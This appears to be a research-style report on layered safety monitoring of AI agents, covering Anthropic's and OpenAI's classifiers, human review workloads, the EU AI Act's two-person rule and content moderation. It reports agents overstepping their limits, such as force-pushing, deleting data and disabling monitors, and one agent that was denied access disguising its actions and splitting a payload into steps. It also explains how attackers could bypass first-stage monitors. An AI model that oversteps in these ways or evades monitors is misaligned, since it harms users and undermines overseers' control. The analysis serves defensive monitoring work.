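Auto mode, which Anthropic added to Claude Code in March 2026, checks a coding agent's actions with a two-stage classifier. Fixed rules allow many actions without sending them to the classifier. These include using tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and editing files inside the project folder. Users can add rules that always allow certain commands. The classifier can't catch a harmful action that these rules allow, so auto mode suspends any rule known to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket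 access to the command line.

The classifier, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It has two stages, which receive the same policy, user messages and tool calls and differ only in the final instruction. The first stage must answer yes or no in a single token and lean toward blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons before deciding. Because the prompts are nearly identical, Claude Code can reuse most of the first stage's computation, so the second stage needs little computation beyond its reasoning.

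Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: real tool calls by its employees, real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages | Share of first-stage flags that the second stage upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms | 5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed | 89% |
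| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed | 96% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For example, recall on the overeager actions fell from 93.4% to 83%, so the second stage kept 83/93.4, or 89%, of the correct flags. Overall, the second stage discarded about 95% of the false alarms, but also 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions and 4% of those on data leaks.

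The reduction in false alarms makes a large difference in long sessions. False alarms would use up Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks after an average of about 235 harmless actions with the first stage alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

Whether the second stage is worth the extra misses depends on how common harmful actions are. Adding it lets through about 10 more of every 100 overeager actions but prevents mistaken blocks on about 8 of every 100 harmless ones. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the second stage is worthwhile unless one miss is worse than about 7,800 mistaken blocks. If 1 in 200 is harmful, that limit falls to about 155. A mistaken block usually just makes the agent retry once, so a miss that destroyed a company's database could easily exceed either limit. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

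### What the second stage missed

The 17% figure is based on about nine missed actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Five or six of those misses came from the second stage, and the share of correct flags it upholds could be from 77% to 95%. The first stage's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.

Anthropic took each case from a session in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward. The set therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also find harder to detect. The synthetic set is much larger, but it covers only data leaks.

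In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. The request was related to the action but did not authorize it. A monitor that reasons at length has more opportunity to produce a mistaken justification like this than one that must answer immediately, which may be why the second stage dropped so many correct flags.

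Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every change did more harm than good. It also tested a version that read only the tool calls, so it couldn't misread user messages as consent. That version missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

These results can't show how strongly the two stages' errors are correlated, because the second stage never judged the actions that the first one cleared. Shared errors are likely, though, because the same model reads nearly the same prompt twice. Neither stage reads the results of the agent's tool calls. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a particular job, neither stage can tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up, however much it reasons.

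### Four versions of Anthropic's weapons safeguard

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first two are the separate and joint classifiers from the previous section. The other two work in two stages. In the third, a small classifier screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which takes about three times as much compute to run. The fourth replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the protected model's activations.

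| Version | Compute cost (first version = 100) | Share of live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Joint classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

All four refuse far less than the system Anthropic described in 2025, which refused 0.38% of live traffic and added 23% to the cost of running the model.

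For the third version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The system refused only 0.036% of traffic, or about 1 in 280 of the escalated exchanges, so the first stage would raise too many false alarms to be useful as a filter on its own.

The compute formula shows why replacing the small classifier saved so much. If one run of the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the third version uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Escalating fewer exchanges could therefore have saved at most 23%, while a first stage that uses less compute could save much more.

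Using the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B as an example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In the fourth version, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives about 0.055 units of compute. This is roughly an eighth of the third version's compute, which matches the eightfold reduction they measured.

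Two-stage checking accounts for only part of the savings. The third version uses 5.4 times less compute than the joint classifier, but its updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut compute threefold.

The fourth version refuses slightly more traffic than the third. The probe may be partly responsible, since it flagged harmless scientific requests more often in tests. The difference in security is less certain than the table suggests. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries against the fourth version, and five in 569,000 against the third. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, testers would still have about an even chance of finding no more than one in the fourth.

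In the paid testing program, no strategy worked on all eight questions against either two-stage version. Experts outside that program found such strategies against the third version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### A weighted score instead of a veto

In auto mode, the second stage can cancel any flag from the first, however strong. Anthropic's probe-based system instead judges each escalated exchange by the weighted score introduced earlier, which gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

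The difference appears when the monitors disagree. In the following examples, the probe escalates any exchange that scores above −2, and the system refuses if the deciding score is above 0. These thresholds are illustrative.

| Probe score | Classifier score | Classifier has the final say | Weighted score decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | Allows | Refuses (0.75) |
| −1 | 0.5 | Refuses | Allows (−0.325) |
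| −3 | 5, if it ran | Allows, since the classifier never runs | Allows, since the classifier never runs |

In the top row, the probe estimates a 95% chance of harm and the classifier estimates 12%. With a veto, an attacker who fools only the classifier gets through. With the weighted score, the classifier's estimate would have to fall below about 2.5% to outweigh the probe. The weighted score isn't always stricter, though. In the middle row, a weak flag from the classifier is not enough because the probe finds little evidence of harm.

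Weighting cannot fix the case in the bottom row. The weighted score would be 0.6, enough for a refusal, but the system never computes it because the probe has already cleared the exchange. An attacker who fools the probe thoroughly enough therefore avoids the second stage. The low first threshold is the main protection against this.

Adding the scores works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make somewhat different mistakes. On a fixed collection of exchanges about weapons, a two-stage system that averaged their scores stopped more attacks than the classifier alone, using about a hundredth of the compute. The classifier accounts for nearly all of that compute, so only about 1% of the exchanges can have reached it, whereas the live system escalates more than five times that share.

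### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's first stage has a simpler task than Anthropic's. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a fast classifier checks only whether content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines whether it falls into a dangerous category, such as help with making a weapon, and whether the user may see it. The system checks users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and its final answers.

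Even a perfect topic classifier would escalate a lot of harmless material, since most questions about biology are harmless. But because it doesn't have to judge intent, a request that hides its purpose will still reach the reasoning monitor if it is recognizably about viruses.

OpenAI published test results for both stages in July 2025:

| Monitor | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Find biology content in material resembling live traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
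| Reasoning monitor | Find dangerous content in difficult biology cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the recalls gives 80%, but this is not a reliable estimate of how much dangerous content the system caught, because the topic classifier's 96% is its recall for all biology, from homework to laboratory work. The two-stage formula requires its recall for dangerous biology, which could be higher if such requests are unmistakably about biology, or lower if attackers disguise the topic.

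The reasoning monitor's 83.8% comes from a different, deliberately difficult test set, which included attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases that biologists had labeled by hand. Recall on typical dangerous requests may well have been higher. The formula also requires the monitor's recall on requests that the topic classifier had flagged, which can't be calculated from separate tests of the classifier and the monitor.

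The precision figures have similar limits. The first means about a quarter of the content the topic classifier escalated was not about biology. The second depends on how many dangerous cases OpenAI put in the test set, so it doesn't predict what share of blocks on live traffic would be correct.

### Activation classifiers and newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, which also covers cybersecurity. The two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have two kinds of topic classifier. One is an updated version of the earlier classifier, and the other reads the model's internal activations. If any classifier flags the content, the reasoning monitor checks it and can block the response.

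The first stage therefore follows the any-flag rule, but a block also needs a flag from the reasoning monitor. The any-flag rule makes misses at the first stage, which are final, less likely. It also adds false alarms, but these only use extra compute unless the reasoning monitor flags them too.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs activation classifiers while the model is writing. If they detect signs that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check. If that check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer; otherwise, the model continues. A false alarm at the first stage therefore makes the user wait briefly.

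Instead of separate figures for each stage, OpenAI reports recall for the whole system, again on deliberately challenging cases:

| Area | Prompts | Model's outputs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

These figures already account for harmful content that the topic classifiers missed, so they don't need to be multiplied by the classifiers' recall. Overall recall is higher than recall on either prompts or outputs, which suggests that a catch at either point counts. If all three columns cover the same conversations, the system often misses both the prompt and the output in the same conversation. In cybersecurity, independent misses would have left about 5% of cases uncaught, but the actual share was 19%. In that case, checking outputs as well as prompts raised recall by only about 6 percentage points.

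Outside tests gave less encouraging results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of harmless ones. SecureBio tested the model and its safeguards together, so either the model's own refusal or a block could stop a prompt. The combination should stop at least as much as the monitors alone on the same cases, so the gap between 66% and 94.8% probably reflects different prompts or different views of what is high-risk.

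The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also looked for attacks that would work across many cybersecurity requests. According to OpenAI, AISI found some in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers could read the reasoning monitor's chain of thought and see the classifiers' verdicts, which ordinary attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to fix the reported attacks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

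OpenAI kept the two-stage design for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, including the activation classifiers and the any-flag rule at the first stage. In SecureBio's tests, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99% to 95.3%. The monitors may not have caused the improvement, because OpenAI had also trained Astra itself to refuse dangerous biology requests more reliably.

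GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna use the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. OpenAI also uses Astra's monitors in dots, its always-on agents. In a comparison, the safeguards blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in dots and 85% in Codex.

Astra has a separate monitor for misalignment, which looks for signs that the agent is exceeding its user's instructions. It reads the agent's chain of thought and actions, and can pause or end a conversation without a flag from the misuse monitors. OpenAI therefore combines the two systems under an any-flag rule, although a block for misuse still requires both stages to agree. The misalignment monitor runs alongside the agent without approving each action in advance, so it may intervene only after a harmful action is complete.

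## What human review costs and how it changes the choice

When alerts go to a person, the combination rule determines how much that person has to read. In the earlier example, three monitors checked a million actions, 100 of them harmful. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, the workload is:

| Rule | Alerts | Review time | Review time per harmful action caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 20,078 | 1,673 hours | 21 hours |
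| Any-flag | 58,901 | 4,908 hours | 49 hours |
| 2-of-3 | 1,274 | 106 hours | 71 minutes |
| All-agree | 59 | 5 hours | 6 minutes |

If the agents take a million actions a week, the any-flag rule needs 123 people reading alerts full-time. The 2-of-3 rule needs three, and under the all-agree rule one person could read the week's alerts in a morning.

A company with fewer reviewers than its rule requires will leave some alerts unread and miss any harmful actions among them. One person working 40 hours can read 480 alerts. The next table shows how many of the 100 harmful actions a team would find each week, assuming reviewers recognize every one they read.

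| Full-time reviewers | Any-flag, random order | 2-of-3, random order | All-agree | Any-flag, most flags first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 34 | 51 | 65 |
| 3 | 2 | 90 | 51 | 90 |
| 123 | 99 | 90 | 51 | 99 |

The any-flag rule has the highest recall of the three rules, but with one reviewer it finds the fewest harmful actions because almost all of its alerts go unread. The last column shows the results when the reviewer starts with actions that all three monitors flagged, then reads those with two flags, and then those with one if time remains. For a team of any size, this ordering does at least as well as each of the fixed rules.

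### When another monitor pays for itself

Suppose a developer is considering adding a monitor under the any-flag rule. The benefit is the harm that only the new monitor catches, and the cost is the time that people spend on its extra false alarms. For an average action, the expected benefit is the probability that the action is harmful, times the increase in recall, times the cost of a missed harm. The expected cost is the probability that the action is harmless, times the increase in the false-alarm rate, times the cost of a review. The new monitor is worth adding if:

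base rate × extra recall × cost of a missed harm > (1 − base rate) × extra false alarms × cost of a review

Reviewing the extra correct alerts also takes time, but there are too few of them to matter when harm is rare.

Adding a second monitor with the usual 80% recall and 2% false-alarm rate, whose errors are independent of the first one's, raises recall from 80% to 96% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 3.96%. Over a million actions at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that means 16 more catches and about 19,600 more false alarms. If a five-minute review costs $5, the extra reviews cost about $98,000.

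- If a missed harm costs $50,000, the 16 catches are worth $800,000, and the second monitor is clearly worth adding.
- If a missed harm costs $2,000, the catches are worth $32,000, and the second monitor costs three times as much as it saves.

The break-even point is about $6,100 per missed harm, or the cost of 1,225 reviews. It rises with each added monitor because fewer harmful actions remain to be caught, while each monitor adds nearly as many false alarms as the last. A third monitor pays for itself only if a miss costs more than about $30,000, and a fourth only if a miss costs more than about $147,000.

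Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, make the same kind of comparison for medical tests, with prevalence as the base rate and the harm of treating a healthy patient as the harm of a false alarm. They compared any, all and majority rules for diagnosing prostate cancer, colorectal cancer and coronary artery disease. The best rule depended on both the probability of disease and the costs and benefits of treatment, so a developer needs to know the equivalents of both to choose well.

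Böttcher and Felder also subtract the cost of the tests themselves. Under an any-flag rule, a second monitor has to check everything the first one cleared, about 98% of actions in this example. At one cent per check, that adds $9,800 per million actions and raises the break-even point to about $6,700. Under an all-agree rule, the second monitor can skip everything the first one cleared, as in a two-stage check.

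The formulas for combined tests assume that the monitors' errors are independent. The break-even condition doesn't require this assumption, and a developer can measure the extra recall and extra false alarms directly on labeled cases. If two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.6 and their false alarms have a correlation of 0.2, the second monitor adds 6.4 catches instead of the 16 expected with independent errors, and the break-even point doubles to about $12,300.

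### How often people catch a dangerous command

So far, we have assumed that the reviewer recognizes every harmful action. Anthropic tested how well people do this in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behavior Anthropic was measuring. They worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

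The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The auto mode classifier, the two-stage monitor described earlier, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

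| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Under the any-flag rule, where either objection is enough to stop a command, the person and the classifier would together have caught 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. Under the all-agree rule, where both must object, they would have caught 137, or 13.0%. Adding the person would therefore have raised the classifier's recall by only 0.6 percentage points under the first rule and removed 85% of its catches under the second.

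The 13.0% figure applies to a system in which a person can overrule any block. It probably understates how well such a system would work, because the testers did not know what the classifier had flagged. A warning beside the prompt might have made them look more closely.

The testers also refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, where it most needed help, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The 5% figure comes from six refusals, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

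Having a person approve every command also takes a lot of time, because they have to review the harmless commands too. At ten seconds per prompt, a million commands take about 2,800 hours. With the testers' 0.6 points of extra recall, that work would catch less than one additional harmful command in 100.

### How far to trust the study

Anthropic designed and paid for the study, and used it to explain why it was making auto mode the default in a product it sells. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs. Developers working on their own code may be more careful.

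Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points in their sessions. Habit may explain some of the fall, but people who approve quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. The decline fits the reviewer fatigue that Turan assumed in the flooding simulation, but it does not show how fast any one person tires.

Anthropic gave no false-alarm rates for the study. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands, so the 89% catch rate should be considered together with the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's earlier test on real tool calls. The study's commands were also chosen to be plainly dangerous. Auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions described earlier. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another benchmark,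 AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, judging how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may work on different tasks. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

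### Why people approve so much

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That would be reasonable if 97% of the commands were safe, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But users have more reasons to reject a plan than a routine command, since a safe plan may still not be what they want.

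Changes to settings are clearer evidence that people find the prompts burdensome. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, so the person no longer acts as a monitor in those sessions.

Reports of actual damage show the same pattern outside Anthropic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. These reports leave out the occasions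 when a prompt worked, so they don't measure how often review fails.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since they may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. One participant refused several requests, then saw the agent continue another way and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. The study suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

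*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch an agent's output, and interrupt it when necessary, read approval requests less closely. They may be relying on their monitoring to catch what they miss in the requests. Only 20% of the developers kept logs of agent actions or audited them, so many would have trouble later finding out what they approved. The study recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, asking only about risky ones, and providing checkpoints that let developers restore the previous state.

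Checkpoints also change the break-even calculation. If restoring a backup cuts the cost of a missed deletion from $50,000 to $500, the second monitor in the example is no longer worth the cost of its false alarms.

### When more alerts mean fewer catches

If reviewers recognize only a share *h* of the harmful actions that reach them, the benefit side of the break-even condition must be multiplied by *h*. When *h* is 13.6%, the break-even point for the second monitor rises from about $6,100 to $45,000 per missed harm. When *h* is 5%, it rises to about $122,000, and even the $50,000 harm no longer justifies the second monitor.

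These figures use a fixed *h*, but the added alerts may lower it, including for harmful actions the first monitor already caught. One monitor sends reviewers 80 out of 100 harmful actions, and two under the any-flag rule send 96. If reviewers recognize 15% of the 80, they stop 12. If the doubled workload lowers their rate to 12%, they stop about 11.5 of the 96, slightly fewer than with one monitor. At these detection rates, adding the second monitor reduces the number of harmful actions stopped if *h* falls by more than a sixth.

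An even smaller fall in *h* cancels the any-flag rule's advantage when the alternative is 2-of-3. With three monitors, any-flag sends reviewers 99 harmful actions and 2-of-3 sends 90, so a fall of about a tenth is enough. Any-flag also sends them 46 times as many alerts.

Anthropic's testers were approving commands during a coding task, which is different from working through a queue of suspicious items. Full-time reviewers, such as online platforms' moderators, may do much better than 13.6%. A developer could measure *h* directly by planting known harmful cases among the alerts, and check whether it falls as the queue grows.

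### Screening millions of sessions at OpenAI

OpenAI limits human review by having a model do most of the reading. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviews the company's internal coding agent sessions within 30 minutes of their end. It reads the whole record, including the agent's reasoning, and assigns suspicious sessions a category and severity level. People see only the sessions that appear problematic.

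Over five months, the monitor scanned tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of these alerts came from employees testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. Spending an hour on each would take little more than one full-time reviewer. If an any-flag system had sent reviewers 5.9% of 20 million sessions, as in the three-monitor example, they would have had about 1.2 million to read.

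A short queue could also mean that the monitor misses a lot. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every session that employees had reported, as well as others they had not. That is encouraging, but employees can report only the misbehavior they notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure the miss rate on real traffic with confidence.

The monitor's alerts also came after the session had ended, so reviewers could investigate and improve the safeguards but could not prevent the action. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried to disguise what it was doing and split a suspicious payload into small steps. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

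The review workload depends on how the agents behave as well as on the monitor. In the system card for GPT-5.6, published later in 2026, OpenAI rated the severity of actions from 0 to 4, with level 3 covering those that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. In simulations based on internal coding traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI saw a similar increase in real internal use. The rates remained low, and only synthetic tests had ever triggered level 4. A higher rate of severe actions gives reviewers more to check, but it also strengthens the case for acting when fewer monitors raise a flag.

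### Matching the rule to the response

An alert can trigger responses other than human review. The next table again uses the three identical monitors and a base rate of 1 in 10,000. It assumes that a missed harm costs $50,000 and that every response stops the harm equally well. The costs of false alarms are illustrative.

| What an alert does | Cost of a false alarm | False alarms that cost as much as one miss | Best of the three rules |
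|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the agent try another way | $0.10 | 500,000 | Any-flag |
| Sends the action to a reviewer | $5 | 10,000 | Any-flag |
| Pauses the session for half an hour | $30 | 1,700 | 2-of-3 |
| Closes a customer's account | $5,000 | 10 | All-agree |

The second row again depends on the reviewer. If reviewers recognize only 13.6% of the harmful actions they see, an alert prevents much less harm on average, and 2-of-3 becomes the best rule for review too.

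Claude Code is close to the first row, and Anthropic says easy retries make false alarms "survivable" in long sessions. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, according to Anthropic. If each block had ended the session, engineers would probably have turned the classifier off.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works on its own for long periods. The monitor follows the whole session, pauses it when it detects signs that the model is evading a restriction, and alerts the user, who can inspect the session and resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt less often. The user knows what they asked for, which a distant reviewer may not. But a user who resumes every paused session out of habit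 overrides correct alerts as well as false ones, just as the testers would have overridden most of the classifier's blocks.

Account bans and police reports warrant agreement between the monitors, because a mistake seriously harms an innocent person. A company can restore an account after an appeal, but it can't undo a police investigation. Even in the three-monitor example, about one all-agree alert in seven is false, so agreement may be enough to open a case for a ban but not to decide it. The company can still block the suspicious action at the first flag while it gathers more evidence.

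### Two people must agree: Article 14(5)

The European Union's AI Act contains an all-agree rule for human reviewers. It applies to remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database). Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organization using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

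Counting the system's own match, three verdicts must all be positive. If either person declines to confirm, the organization cannot act on the identification. The rule is meant to prevent action on false matches, even though some correct ones will go unused. The Act's recital 73, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the reason as the "significant consequences for persons" of an incorrect match.

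How much protection the second person adds depends on how independent the two people's errors are. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches they check. If their errors are independent, both confirm 1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, both confirm 4.6%. Requiring both people to confirm causes a moderate increase in missed matches. If each confirms 95% of correct matches, both confirm about 90% when their errors are independent and 92% when the correlation is 0.4.

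According to the recital, the two people may come from the same organization, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Colleagues with the same training looking at the same two photographs could easily make the same mistake, or both defer to the machine. Even if their checks were independent, 75% of false matches would still get through if each person confirmed 86% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. Another paragraph of Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the tendency to defer to it, which the Article calls automation bias.

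The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the requirement may be absent in some of the cases where a mistake would do the most damage.

The requirement will apply to these systems from 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, sets that date, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same one. Most systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterward, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

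## What content moderation shows

Social media platforms have combined automated flags with human judgment for years, on billions of posts. Two companies have changed how much agreement they require before removing content. YouTube dropped its human check for many videos in 2020, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began requiring more confirmation in 2025.

### From a signal to a removal

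Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes several moderation signals. Rate limits stop accounts that post as fast as a bot. Matching software recognizes copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. AI models assess new material, and users report material too.

Either a user report or an AI flag can send a post to human reviewers, so their queue roughly follows the any-flag rule. Software then sorts the queue by severity, how widely each post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules.

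Platforms usually require stronger evidence to remove content than to flag it for review. A match with previously removed content is normally enough for removal, because the original has already been reviewed. YouTube lets software remove spam and re-uploads of videos it has already reviewed, but sends its other automated flags to a reviewer.

User reports are much weaker evidence. In the first half of 2025, people in the EU sent Facebook about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content, and about 19% led it to remove or restrict something. If Facebook had removed posts on a single report, about four in five of those removals would have been wrong by its own standards. The share varies between platforms. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, counted 9 actions for every 100 items reported to Facebook as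 illegal in the second half of 2025, and 64 for every 100 on X. A low share could mean that users report harmless posts or that the platform wrongly clears harmful ones.

A high AI score can also remove a post without a person. How often this happens depends on the type of violation, as Meta's figures for Facebook in the EU show for the first half of 2025:

| Violation | Posts removed | Share removed automatically |
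|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.68 million | 11% |

Software can often recognize nudity from the image alone, but whether a comment is bullying or a threat may depend on who wrote it and to whom.

Facebook can also demote a post, which means showing it to fewer people. In those six months, it demoted about 285,000 violent or graphic posts in the EU, all automatically, and removed about 26,000, 44% of them automatically. A mistaken demotion does less damage than a mistaken removal, so Facebook can demote posts on weaker evidence.

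### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube normally used software to flag videos and people to decide whether to remove them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. When the pandemic sent reviewers home, the company could either remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check or let software remove videos by itself. It chose to let software act alone, so for many videos, removal no longer required both the software and a person to agree.

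Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020. Software first detected 95% of them. YouTube says the number of removals was more than double the previous quarter's total. In violent extremism and child safety, where it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, removals more than tripled.

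Appeals rose too, according to The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Reinstatements nearly quadrupled while removals roughly doubled, so the share of removed videos that YouTube reinstated about doubled. That is consistent with dropping the second check, but it doesn't reveal the false-alarm rate, because nobody appealed about 97% of the removals. Successful appeals show that at least 1.4% of removals were mistakes, and failed appeals suggest that about another 1.4% were correct.

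YouTube chose not to wait for reviewers because it wanted to miss fewer harmful videos, but the figures also don't show how many it would have missed by waiting.

YouTube could take down a video on a single automated verdict, but it had a stricter rule for strikes, the penalties that can eventually close a channel. If no person had reviewed the video, YouTube issued a strike only when it had very high confidence in the violation.

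### Meta asks for more agreement

Meta moved in the opposite direction in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would require much higher confidence before removing content, and acknowledged that this meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff". Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation* quotes the announcement.

Meta was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the main remedies were to switch off automated systems that made too many errors, give other classifiers more signals, raise thresholds, and require several layers of review before some removals. Meta also began using large language models for a second opinion on some posts before acting.

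The extra reviews and second opinions move Meta toward the all-agree rule, because a post can stay up if any layer clears it. Language models also take some posts out of the human review queue when they are highly confident that the posts break no rule. This saves reviewers' time, but if a model is wrong, no reviewer sees the post unless another signal brings it back.

Meta's moderation mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. By the second quarter they were down by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first global precision figures, which were above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram for that quarter. By mid-2026 precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

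Better precision probably explains only part of the fall in mistakes. If one or two removals in ten were wrong at the end of 2024, precision was between 80% and 90%. Even a rise from 80% to 91% would cut mistakes by only 55% if the number of removals stayed the same. Mistakes fell by more than 75%, which suggests that Meta was also removing much less content. This comparison is rough because the figure for mistakes covers the United States, while the figure for precision is global.

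To look for misses, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating posts. On Facebook, the figure for violent and graphic content changed as follows:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
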